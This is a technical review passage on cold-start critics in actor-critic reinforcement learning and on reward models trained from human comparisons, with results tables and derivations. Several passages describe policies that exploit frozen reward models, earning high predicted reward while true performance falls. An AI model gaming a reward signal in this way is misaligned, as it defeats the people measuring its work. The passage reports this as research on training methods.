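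Two further tests addressed the cold start. In one, the program used the batch average in place of the critic for the first 50 steps on Sokoban and the first 25 on FrozenLake, while the critic went on learning. In the other, the critic trained alone for 200 steps before the policy began training. Both changes made learning faster and steadier. Using the batch average takes much less computation, because the 200-step warm-up is as long as the whole main run on FrozenLake. Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from a warm-up in their small maths test, so the gain evidently depends on the task.

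The main comparison added WebShop, in which a model shops on a simulated website, and a set of competition maths problems. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that drops the attempts whose rewards vary least, and DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

| Success rate | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
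| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

EVPO performed best on every task. It used the batch average often at the start and less as the critic improved, except on FrozenLake, where the trend reversed around step 80 as progress stalled. A threshold of zero worked better than thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2.

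The small differences in the table mean little because each figure is the best checkpoint's score on 32 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and the researchers give no error bars. They also calculate explained variance per prompt in the algorithm but over all 128 attempts in the Sokoban measurement. A critic that predicted only how hard each puzzle was would therefore score well on the Sokoban measurement even though its per-prompt explained variance would be zero.

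### When the critic is worth its poor start

Ordinary PPO had no protection from its untrained critic, yet it clearly beat GRPO on three of the four tasks. The scores on the fourth, maths, are too close to call. PPO trained for 500 steps on Sokoban and GRPO for only 400, but they trained equally long on the other tasks. A bad start is therefore not enough to rule out using a critic. In the three tasks PPO won, an answer consists of several moves, and a trained critic can distinguish the good moves from the bad ones.

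Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs and found that much depends on the batch size. Larger batches average out noise but leave bias untouched. For a batch of $B$ attempts, they approximate how well the estimated gradient lines up with the true one by

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the alignment that an unlimited batch would reach, with 1 for a perfect match, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose a critic-based method has $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, and a critic-free one has $c = 1$ and $\nu = 1{,}000$. With 100 attempts, the critic-based method reaches an alignment of 0.57 and the critic-free one 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 attempts, and at 10,000 the critic-based method reaches 0.80 and the critic-free one 0.95.

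In the control tasks, PPO led at the smallest batch sizes in five of the six settings, even though its critics began as constants. At the largest batch sizes, GRPO led or tied in 15 of 18 comparisons. It most often overtook the versions of PPO that relied heavily on the critic's estimates. PPO with $\lambda = 1$, which avoids bootstrapping bias by using the critic only as a baseline, scored within 0.004 of the version with the lightest bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1.

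Wei and colleagues trained their critics in advance for language models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal, so their results don't show the effect of starting with an untrained critic. PPO with 128 attempts per update performed as well as GRPO with 512, and used 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 attempts per update, the two methods performed equally well, but GRPO needed 18 to 29% less computing time because it had no critic to train.

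## Ways to make a critic useful before the policy relies on it

In critic warm-up, the program makes complete attempts and trains the critic on the observed returns before the policy starts learning from the critic. Wei and colleagues used this method to avoid a cold start in their terminal experiments. The training targets include none of the critic's estimates, so this is ordinary supervised learning. The difficulty is finding attempts that resemble the ones the critic will later evaluate.

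### Whose returns to use

In robotics, engineers often start a policy by behavioural cloning, which trains it to copy an expert's recorded actions. The recordings also contain the expert's rewards, so they could be used to train the critic too. Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, suspected that this would mislead the critic, because an imperfect clone earns different returns from the expert. If the expert always gets a robot across a beam and earns 100, a critic trained on the recordings predicts 100. The clone often falls off, but when it does get across, its advantage is zero, so it learns nothing from its success. Kernbach and colleagues therefore run the cloned policy and train the critic on the returns it earns.

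Time limits can distort these returns. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that could walk forever has a value of 100 at every step. If the simulator stops the episode after 1,000 steps, the return recorded at the last step is only 1. Kernbach and colleagues let the warm-up episodes run past the limit. If no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$, the part of the return still missing after $k$ extra steps is at most

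$$\frac{\gamma^{k}\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

In this example, 688 extra steps bring it below 0.1.

The experiments covered 15 simulated tasks and used experts that earned 65% of the target return. In the tasks where ordinary PPO reached the target, pretraining both the policy and the critic cut the number of steps needed by 86.1% on average, counting the steps for the demonstrations and the warm-up. Pretraining only the policy cut it by 69.0%. In two tasks, Ant and Walker2D, a cloned policy with an untrained critic fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 steps. Critic warm-up reduced this drop in some tasks, but in three of the 15 it gave no advantage over pretraining the policy alone.

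An earlier method called PIRL starts PPO immediately but freezes the policy until the critic's loss levels off. It needed more steps than Kernbach and colleagues' method in 13 of the 15 tasks, possibly because PPO's usual targets include the critic's own estimates, whereas their method used complete returns.

### Why a reward model makes a poor critic

An engineer could initialize a language model's critic with the reward model's weights, but the critic may then undervalue unfinished answers. A reward model learns to judge finished answers, whereas a critic has to predict the final reward from a partial one. If the policy will complete a half-written proof correctly 80% of the time, the proof's value is 0.8, yet a reward model might score it 0.1 because it has no conclusion. The score then rises as the proof nears its end, and each rise is a positive TD error. With $\lambda$ below 1, the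 policy gets credit for approaching a conclusion even if the argument is unsound, and it may learn to finish too early.

VC-PPO (Yufeng Yuan and colleagues, 2025) pretrains the critic on answers from the initial policy and uses separate values of $\lambda$ for the critic and the policy. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adopts this separation to train language models to reason at length. Its critic trains with $\lambda = 1$, so the critic's target is the observed result, however long the answer is.

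Setting $\lambda = 1$ adds noise. The critic can average this noise out over many answers, but in the policy's updates it may obscure the differences between good and bad tokens. Shen and colleagues therefore use a length-dependent $\lambda = 1 - 1/(\alpha L)$ for the policy, with $\alpha = 1.5$, which gives the final result a weight of about 0.51 at the first token of a long answer. The remaining weight goes to the critic's estimates, so the critic has to be reasonably accurate before policy training starts.

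### Answers that the first policy rarely gives

A critic trained only on the initial policy's answers may learn little about the answers a better policy will give. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with a 35-billion-parameter model, only 5.0% of the initial policy's answers longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so a critic trained only on early answers could easily learn that long answers fail. After 1,600 training steps, 61.8% of answers that long were correct. Correct answers earned +1 and wrong ones −1, so their average return rose from −0.90 to +0.24.

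Shen and colleagues pretrained a critic on pooled answers from policies of different strengths. Early in the policy's training, this critic had higher explained variance than one pretrained only on the initial policy's answers, but the gap narrowed as both kept training. After 1,600 steps, the average score on seven benchmarks was 80.8 with the pooled critic and 79.9 with the other.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because the pooled critic also had five times as many answers to learn from and nearly ten times as many tokens. The answers also came from earlier experiments, so the remedy requires an already trained strong policy. Pooling also introduces an error. If a weak policy solves a problem 20% of the time and a strong one 80%, a critic trained equally on both will predict 50% before the answer begins, which is wrong for either. The critic must correct this by continuing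 to train on the current policy's answers.

Shen and colleagues also examined why these critics are hard to train at first. The critic is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer, called a value head, that produces a single number. They found that the head had only 2,048 parameters but accounted for over 99% of the squared size of the gradient during the first ten updates. Training programs often use gradient clipping, which shrinks the whole gradient in proportion when it is too large, so a large gradient in the head can hold back learning in the rest of the network.

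Raising the clipping limit from 1 to 10 reduced the share of updates affected by clipping from 99.7% to 12.5%. The final loss was 0.20 with either limit and with no limit, so this test gives little reason to think that the looser limit matters. Starting the critic's head with much smaller random weights had a clearer effect, reducing the average loss over the first 20 updates from 0.72 to 0.45. A critic that always output 0 would have a loss of 0.5, so the critic with the larger starting weights was at first worse than a constant.

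The critic also helps to choose which problems the policy attempts. Before the policy writes any answers, the program combines the critic's forecast $p_c$ of the chance of success with the problem's record of $S$ successes in $N$ attempts:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{S + 3p_c}{N + 3}$$

It then favours problems with $\hat{p}$ near 0.5, which are neither hopeless nor easy. This lets the critic influence its own training data, so a bad forecast could keep a useful problem out of training. Two details limit this risk. The forecast counts for only as much as three attempts, so if the critic predicts 0.9 and the policy fails five times, the estimate drops to 0.34. In the main runs, every problem the program considered also had at least a 30% chance of acceptance.

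With eight answers per problem, Shen and colleagues' full method scored 80.5 on the 35-billion-parameter model, compared with 76.4 for a recent version of GRPO. Without the critic's help in choosing problems, their method scored 79.0. With one answer per problem, it scored 80.9, compared with 70.4 for the better of two methods without a critic. Training and running the critic made each policy update take 27 to 40% longer than with GRPO. The researchers did not systematically repeat their runs, so small differences between these scores may be due to chance.

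### Warm-up in T1

The largest reported change in explained variance comes from *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out command-line tasks. In one run, the critic began untrained, and its explained variance started at −33.6 and was negative for 30 of the 58 logged steps. In a later run, they loaded a critic already trained on one pass through a set of tasks and gave it two batches to readjust. Its explained variance was never negative and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

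An explained variance of −33.6 means that the variance of the critic's errors was 34.6 times that of the returns. The reward in the first run was 0 or 1, so if half the attempts had succeeded, the errors would have had a standard deviation of about 2.9. Yang and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$, so these errors made the policy's updates noisier without biasing them.

However, the two runs differed in more than the warm-up. The first started from the base model, and the second from a version already trained on examples of successful work. They also used different sets of tasks, and only the second is known to have used routing replay, which makes the trainer use the same parts of the network that produced each token. The reward changed between the runs too, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate its effect because of these other differences. For the same reason, the effect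 of the warm-up can't be isolated either.

The new reward may itself have raised explained variance. The second run gave a reward of 1/20 for each automatic check that the model's work passed, instead of 1 for a completed task. Half the tasks had no more than about four checks, while the largest had about 35. A critic could therefore predict much of the variation in returns by estimating the number of checks from the instructions, even if it couldn't distinguish good work from bad.

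On the main benchmark, the first run raised the model's score from 43.8% to 47.2%, and the second raised it from 49.4% to 64.0%. How much the warm-up contributed is unknown. It also didn't avoid the cold start altogether. Yang and colleagues describe the trained critic as the first run's lasting contribution, so the second run had a good critic because the first had already gone through the phase when the critic was poor. This kind of warm-up is worthwhile if several later runs can reuse the critic, but the first run still has to go through the cold start.

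### Group comparisons until the critic is ready

If no pretrained critic is available, the policy can learn from another signal until the critic improves. Pan and colleagues used a batch average for this, and *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses group comparisons.

SAO, a method by Zhenyu Hou and colleagues, trains on one answer per prompt. It can use each answer as soon as it is complete, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest answer in every group. But without a group average, SAO needs a good critic as its baseline, and its pretrained critic isn't publicly available. Bai and colleagues rebuilt the method without that critic and called their version LiSAO. Its critic was a copy of the 4-billion-parameter policy with a new value head. They trained this critic alone for ten steps before they began training the policy.

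They compared LiSAO with GRPO on maths problems in two settings, one where the model wrote only text and another where it could also run Python code. When the policy began to learn at step 10, the critic's explained variance was about −3 with text only and −5 with Python. It reached zero at about step 30 with text only and step 36 with Python. LiSAO set the policy's $\lambda$ the same way as Shen and colleagues did, so the critic's errors could bias the policy as well as add noise.

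On competition problems that the model had not trained on, text-only LiSAO trailed text-only GRPO by 9.9 percentage points at step 100, 11.1 at step 200 and 1.7 at step 500. With Python, LiSAO trailed by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500.

In the Python setting, the timing suggests that the critic caused LiSAO's early lag behind GRPO. By step 25, LiSAO was solving about 44% of its training problems and GRPO about 55%, and the gap later closed as the critic improved. With text only, the two performed similarly for about 50 steps. LiSAO then fell behind, some 20 steps after the critic's explained variance had turned positive, and by step 100 it was solving 54% of its training problems to GRPO's 67%. A cold critic doesn't easily explain this later gap, unless the early updates did damage that took time to appear.

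Another explanation is that positive explained variance was too weak a test. A critic can pass it just by predicting how hard each problem is, as in Pan and colleagues' Sokoban measurement, and GRPO's group average already accounts for that difficulty. Bai and colleagues suggest that a critic adds little when the answer is a single stretch of text with one result at the end. With Python, the critic can divide credit among separate steps.

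The remedy, Li2SAO, begins with eight answers per prompt. The policy learns from group comparisons as in GRPO, while the critic learns to predict each answer's reward minus the group average. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the critic's targets are 0.75 for the correct answers and −0.25 for the others. A critic that relies only on the problem's difficulty can do no better than predict 0 for all eight. When a right and a wrong answer begin with the same words, the critic's training skips those words because they can't explain the different results. A further penalty applies if the critic doesn't rate a finished correct answer clearly above a wrong one.

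The program switches to one answer per prompt once the critic explains more than 20% of the variance within groups and correctly ranks more than 65% of pairs of right and wrong answers. The critic must pass both tests for ten steps in a row, and the switch can't come before step 60 or after step 150. It came at step 142 with text only and step 137 with Python. The critic took far longer to distinguish between answers to the same problem than LiSAO's critic took to reach an explained variance of zero. The thresholds differ, but this fits the idea that LiSAO's policy began to rely on a critic whose predictions reflected little beyond the difficulty of the problem.

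| After 500 steps | GRPO | LiSAO | Li2SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, text only | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Accuracy, with Python | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |
| Training time, text only | 36.4 hours | 31.8 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Training time, with Python | 39.6 hours | 35.5 hours | 33.1 hours |

The times for GRPO come from the faster of two ways of dividing eight processors between writing answers and training. The group phase adds little to Li2SAO's time because answers are still short at that stage, so the program doesn't wait long for the slowest answer.

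Li2SAO also led at step 100, with 42.5% for text only, compared with 35.1% for GRPO and 25.2% for LiSAO, though some of these differences may be chance. Bai and colleagues tested a variant whose critic learned ordinary returns during the group phase. At step 100, with text only, it solved 29.4% of the 2025 competition problems, while the full method solved 39.0%. The full method's policy was still learning from group comparisons then, rather than from the critic. Unless the variant switched early, its policy was too, so the critic's training could hardly have caused the gap of nearly ten points. If separate runs can differ that much by chance, the final leads of one to five points are weak evidence.

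The switch also changes what the critic has to predict. In the group phase it learns to predict about 0 at the start of every answer, but after the switch it should predict 0.8 for a problem that the policy solves 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that passing the readiness tests doesn't guarantee that the critic will predict these new values accurately. It has to learn them while the policy is already using its estimates. Even so, accuracy on the training problems held up after the switch.

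### Letting the critic learn faster

A critic that starts out accurate can become inaccurate, because the true values change whenever the policy does. Many programs therefore update the critic faster than the policy. Shen and colleagues set the critic's learning rate to five times the policy's and train the critic twice on each batch and the policy once. LiSAO uses the same ratio of learning rates. Yang and colleagues say their critic's learning rate is 30 times the policy's, but the rates they list differ by a factor of 15.

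Shen and colleagues cite the two-timescale argument from 1999 work by Vijay Konda and John Tsitsiklis. If the critic learns much faster than the policy, the critic's target hardly moves while it learns, so it can get close to the current policy's true values. The policy's updates then use estimates that are nearly right.

A simple calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the true value of a state rises by $d$ with each policy update, and the critic then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards one new return. Each critic update leaves $1-\alpha$ of the gap, and each policy update adds $d$ to it. The gap therefore settles, on average, at

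$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,d}{\alpha}$$

A larger $\alpha$ shrinks this lag but makes the critic follow chance results more closely. If the returns have variance $\sigma^2$, the noise in the estimate has variance $\alpha\sigma^2/(2-\alpha)$. For $d = 0.001$ and returns of 0 or 1 with variance 0.25, the typical errors are:

| $\alpha$ | Lag | Noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.099 | 0.035 | 0.105 |
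| 0.03 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.070 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

A faster critic helps up to a point, and the best speed depends on how quickly the policy changes. Slowing the policy also reduces the critic's lag without adding noise, but the policy then takes longer to improve.

Better predictions don't guarantee a better policy. In smaller runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. Explained variance rose from −39 to +0.11, but the average reward stayed flat across the settings they compared. They concluded that the tasks and their rewards needed attention, since even a perfect critic can't make up for rewards that are almost always 0.

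### When a fresh critic can guide the policy

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, found that a critic kept from pretraining can be worse than a new one. They trained simulated robot arms, first on recorded attempts and then by trial and error. The usual approach trains a policy and a critic on the recordings and keeps both. Li and colleagues instead trained only the policy at first, by having it imitate the recorded behaviour. They then started a new critic and trained it on the recordings for only 10,000 updates, which took about 30 seconds, before the trial-and-error phase.

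On a puzzle task, one algorithm reached a success rate of about 0.7 with the new critic and less than 0.4 with the inherited one. The new critic also clearly helped on a task with three cubes, but the two approaches mostly performed alike on three tasks from another benchmark. Li and colleagues argue that long training on weak or failed attempts makes a critic underestimate what a better policy could achieve. Consistent with this, the inherited critic's estimates stayed low on one cube task while the new critic's rose quickly. However, under the usual approach, most of the algorithms also let the critic shape the policy during the first phase, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the critic.

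During the 10,000 updates, one version of the policy only continued copying the recordings, while the other also learned from the new critic's estimates. The second version generally did better later, most clearly on the harder cube tasks, although the policy had been expected to need protection from the critic during those updates. This seems to conflict with the evidence from LiSAO, but the new critic had several safeguards that LiSAO's critic lacked.

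The main one is that the policy kept learning to imitate the recordings. In simplified form, for a single action $a$, it minimised

$$\beta\,(a - a_0)^2 - Q(s,a)$$

where $a_0$ is the action that the cloned behaviour would produce and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy must imitate it. At the minimum,

$$a = a_0 + \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}$$

With $\beta = 100$, even a critic with an arbitrary slope of 10 moves the action by only 0.05, and the action moves back once the slope is corrected. PPO and similar methods limit how far the policy moves in each update, but without a term like this, many small steps in the wrong direction can add up.

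The recordings also protected the critic's training data, because the policy could not remove good actions from them during the warm-up. LiSAO's policy, by contrast, wrote the answers from which its critic learned. The 10,000 updates made up only 0.5% of training, but LiSAO's policy began to learn after just ten steps of critic training. Li and colleagues report that their critic converged quickly, so the policy probably spent most of the warm-up learning from a critic that was no longer cold.

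Joint training may also help keep the critic's estimates current as the policy changes. If the policy only imitates during the warm-up, the critic learns the value of the cloned behaviour, and its estimates become outdated as soon as the policy begins to follow them. If the two learn together, the critic's targets already include the actions that the changing policy prefers. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

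The length of the warm-up made little difference in the tests, which ranged from none to 100,000 updates, though training could be unstable without a warm-up. The program continues to train on the recordings alongside new experience, so even a critic with no warm-up soon learns from the same data.

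## Reward models trained on human comparisons and demonstrations

A program can start training its critic without human help as long as it receives rewards. When human judgement is the only measure of success, those rewards have to come from a reward model, which must first learn from people. Raters usually compare two answers, or two short clips of behaviour, and choose the better one.

If the model scores the two at $r(A)$ and $r(B)$, its predicted probability that the rater chooses A is

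$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. The score of a clip is the sum of the model's scores for its steps. Training minimises the loss

$$L = -\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$$

which raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, each in proportion to $1 - P$.

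Suppose a new model scores both answers at 0. It predicts 0.5, and its loss is 0.69. If the rater picks A and the step size is 1, A's score rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5, so the model now gives A a 73% chance. A model that starts out wrong gets a stronger correction. If it had scored B higher by 3, it would have given A a 5% chance, and each score would have moved by 0.95. (In a network the scores share parameters, so the exact numbers would differ.)

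The rater's choice does not depend on the reward model's predictions, so a useless model does not by itself prevent training. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines online training from human feedback as starting with a reward estimate of zero and no data. The first policy is then the same as the original, because a model that scores every answer equally gives no reason to change it.

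The harder problem is choosing which examples to show people. A label corrects the reward model's scores for the two outputs compared and for similar ones. If both outputs are gibberish, the rater's choice reveals little about good outputs.

### The loop of 2017

Earlier researchers had learned rewards from comparisons on small problems. Christiano and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks, and they ran the policy, collected human comparisons and trained the reward model at the same time. Each revision of the reward model's scores changed the policy's behaviour, which produced new clips for people to compare.

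Clips from the untrained policy made up a quarter of the comparisons on the simulated robots and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. These clips were informative enough because raters could apply their instructions even to random movement. For the one-legged robot, the instructions ranked movement to the right highest, then standing still, then movement to the left, and used height to break ties. Raters could therefore compare clips in which the robot fell over at once by the direction it fell.

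Christiano and colleagues also removed hints about the task. In the standard versions, an episode ends when the robot falls, which by itself reveals part of the goal. They replaced such endings with a penalty that the program had to learn about from the comparisons.

Each comparison took a rater three to five seconds, so a whole experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. In other versions of the experiments, a program simulated the rater using the true reward. With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward, possibly because the reward model had learned to assign reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, much as a critic does.

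The Atari results were more mixed. Simulated labels came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never matched it on Space Invaders and Breakout. Labels from real raters were usually about as useful as simulated ones or slightly worse. They were better on the driving game Enduro, because the raters gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. A program that learned from the game's score had to pass cars by luck before it could learn anything.

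Collecting all the labels at the start led to the endless Pong rallies described earlier. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An early Pong player rarely scores, so its clips presumably show many lost points and few won. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the policy learns. On Atari they also trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that new labels would carry enough weight.

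### Better first comparisons

In some games, random play produces nothing worth comparing. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues tested the same kind of loop on nine games, mostly with simulated labels, in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are hard to find, the program made no progress from comparisons alone.

One remedy was to have the policy imitate recorded human play before anyone compared clips, so that the first comparisons showed competent behaviour. On Q*bert, 1,100 labels with demonstrations gave better results than 6,800 without them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Even a fifth of the recordings, often a single game, helped considerably.

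Recordings of human play can also supply labels. Ibarz and colleagues paired each early clip of the agent's play with a clip of human play and automatically marked the human one as better. This helped on games that were hard to explore. It hurt on Breakout, where the human players had missed the best strategy, so the labels were wrong even though they didn't depend on the reward model.

Where nobody can demonstrate the task, the policy can explore before it asks for any labels. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, first trained simulated robots for 10,000 steps on a reward for novelty:

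$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s_k \rVert$$

$s_k$ is the $k$-th nearest of the states the robot has already visited, so the reward is high in unfamiliar states. Fixed code computes this reward without using any information about the task. The reward is meant to replace twitching with varied, coherent movement that a rater can judge.

Lee and colleagues used 1,400 labels from a simulated rater to match the performance of the same algorithm trained on the true reward in three walking and running tasks. Their reimplementation of the 2017 method did not match its own learning algorithm trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels available. Adding the exploration phase to the older method improved it on two of the three tasks. A human trainer taught the one-legged robot a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. The trainers were the researchers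 themselves and the learning algorithm was also more efficient, so the reduction can't be attributed to exploration alone.

A program can also choose which pairs to show people. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many pairs as they needed, and sent people the pairs for which the models' predictions varied most. If the three models predict that A wins with probability 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, a label will correct at least one of them substantially. If they all predict 0.5, the variance is zero and the pair is not selected, although a label could be just as informative.

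Choosing which comparisons to label by how much the reward models disagree has a poor record. It worsened performance on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, and Ibarz and colleagues found it no better than choosing at random. Lee and colleagues saw a benefit for a four-legged robot but not on two simpler tasks. The method is probably weakest at the start, when the models disagree because of their random initial settings, so their disagreement can't indicate which labels would help.

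Language models avoid much of the bootstrapping problem because a pretrained model already writes readable answers, and the reward model can start from the same network. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) took a 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. Only the new layer started with random weights.

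Their online method updates the policy after the first batch of 64 comparisons, with no separate warm-up. Several features of the design limit the harm a poor reward model can do. For an answer $Y$ paired with another answer $Y'$, the policy's learning signal is

$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without $\epsilon$, the signal is zero when the reward model rates the two answers equally, and it stays between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. A further penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its recent versions.

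Without the small constant $\epsilon$, performance collapsed after a number of batches. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse but gave worse results. If the model gives one answer a 70% chance, the two signals would be +0.2 and −0.2 without $\epsilon$, and +0.25 and −0.15 with $\epsilon = 0.05$. The constant therefore makes the policy reinforce good answers slightly more than it suppresses bad ones.

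### What current practice has kept

The loop has barely changed. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round samples a prompt and two answers from the current policy, obtains a preference, adds it to the data, refits the reward model and updates the policy. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual reason for collecting new data, which is that a fixed dataset limits learning to the kinds of answers it covers.

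Researchers have also returned to choosing comparisons by uncertainty. The full method of Asghari and colleagues attaches several scoring layers to one pretrained network and uses the differences between them to select answers for comparison. Starting from a pretrained network may make this more reliable than it was in 2017, since the scoring layers share a good representation of the text and have less to learn. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* gives another approach, which adds a term to the reward model's loss:

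$$L(r) - \alpha\, J^{\star}(r)$$

$J^{\star}(r)$ is how well the best policy would do, relative to a fixed reference policy, if $r$ were the true reward. Among reward models that fit the labels about equally well, the term favours those with a higher $J^{\star}(r)$. The policy then tries answers that the favoured model scores highly, and the next labels show whether those answers are as good as predicted.

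For language models, pretraining has largely replaced exploration from scratch. Both are meant to make sure that the first comparisons involve behaviour worth judging.

### How a reward model goes stale

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the answers in the comparisons. Optimisation makes this worse because the policy learns to produce answers that the model overrates. For example, if 16 new answers are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent, with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring answer will be overrated by about 1.8 on average.

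Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new policies on them from scratch. The new policies did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside their reward models, even though a finished reward model should have made the task easier. They did much worse on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward kept rising while the game score fell. When labelling continued during training, policies exploited the reward model only temporarily, because raters saw the bad behaviour as soon as it became common and marked it down.

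McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained a policy and a reward model together on a simulated running robot, froze the reward model, and used it to train new, randomly initialised policies. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps in total. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new policies worse. They trained ten reward models per setting and five new policies on each, so a single unlucky run can't explain the result.

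The range of behaviour in the labelled comparisons is a better explanation. With 8 million steps, the first policy quickly became good, and nearly all the labelled clips showed fast running. With 1 million, the clips ranged from poor to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that reward models trained on the 8-million-step clips could rank good runs but gave poor guidance to a policy starting from scratch, which needs a reward that distinguishes better stumbling from worse.

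A reward model can fail on behaviour that the policy no longer produces, as well as on behaviour it has not yet produced. The 2017 Atari program probably had this weakness, because by the end of training it had discarded the labels from its untrained policy. This did not harm the policy trained alongside the reward model, but it would have been a problem for someone who saved only the reward model and used it to train a new policy from scratch. The danger should be smaller for language models, where a new policy usually starts from a competent pretrained network.

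McKinney and colleagues also built a small environment with two rooms, where the reward came from staying in the inner one. The first policy rarely visited the outer room, so the labels hardly constrained the scores there. Some new policies trained with a single reward model pursued falsely high scores and earned almost no reward, while every new policy trained with the average of five models did at least as well as the first policy. If the five models' errors are independent, averaging cuts their typical size by more than half, so a falsely high score is less likely to exceed the true reward. Training the first policy for longer did not clearly worsen the results in this setting. All the experiments used simulated labels on simple tasks.

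A smaller problem arises when an algorithm stores past experience together with its rewards, because those rewards become outdated whenever the reward model changes. Lee and colleagues rescored all stored experience after every update, which improved results considerably on the four-legged robot. Christiano and colleagues had avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn only from fresh experience, but these need much more of it.

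Asghari and colleagues compared several schedules for collecting comparisons and training language models. The fixed schedule collected every comparison on answers from the initial policy, fitted one reward model, and then trained the policy. A periodic schedule collected 25,600 comparisons at a time and retrained the reward model and policy from scratch after each round, using all the labels so far. The online schedules updated both after every 64 comparisons. The best online schedule, which chose its comparisons by uncertainty, needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the fixed schedule with 200,000.

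That tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh data, selected comparisons and the constant $\epsilon$, so refreshing the reward model accounts for only part of it. The fixed version kept its best checkpoint, so a late collapse does not explain its lower efficiency. The main weakness is that a larger reward model both simulated the human raters and judged the final answers, so a policy that learned that model's quirks would also have scored well. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels by extrapolating from these runs.

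New human comparisons cost money, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) tries to update the reward model on the policy's latest answers without them. One simple method it tests is to take the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest, and train on them as if a person had preferred the higher-scored one. This can widen the gap between the two scores, but there is no human label to correct the reward model if it ranked them in the wrong order.

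### Expert answers as labels

People have written many good answers, even to questions that can't be checked automatically. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov use such answers to train a judge and a policy together in *Escaping the Verifier* (2025). They call the judge a critic, but it compares answers instead of predicting returns, so it is a kind of reward model.

The judge has to distinguish an expert's answer from the policy's. The program assembles each pair, so it can label the answers correctly without relying on the judge, and the expert answers serve as a grounding signal. But the label only indicates who wrote an answer, not how good it is.

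The method starts from a standard result. If a policy maximises a reward $r$ while paying a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^{\star}(a \mid q) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q)\, e^{r(a,q)/\beta}$$

for answer $a$ to question $q$. Cai and colleagues ask which reward would make this policy most likely to produce the expert answers. The gradient for the reward's parameters $\phi$ is

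$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\big[\nabla_\phi r\big]\Big)$$

Training therefore raises the reward for expert answers and lowers the reward for the policy's answers. Once the policy's answers have the same distribution as the experts', the two effects cancel and the reward stops changing.

In an early version, the judge saw one answer at a time and classified it as the expert's or the policy's. As the policy improved, these classifications became nearly random, so the policy's reward was mostly noise. In the final version, the judge sees an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and can also declare a tie. The judge gets a reward of 1 for identifying the expert's answer and $\tau_{\text{crit}}$ for a tie. The policy gets 1 if the judge mistakes its answer for the expert's and $\tau_{\text{pol}}$ for a tie.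 Both write out their reasoning before answering, and both are trained with a version of GRPO.

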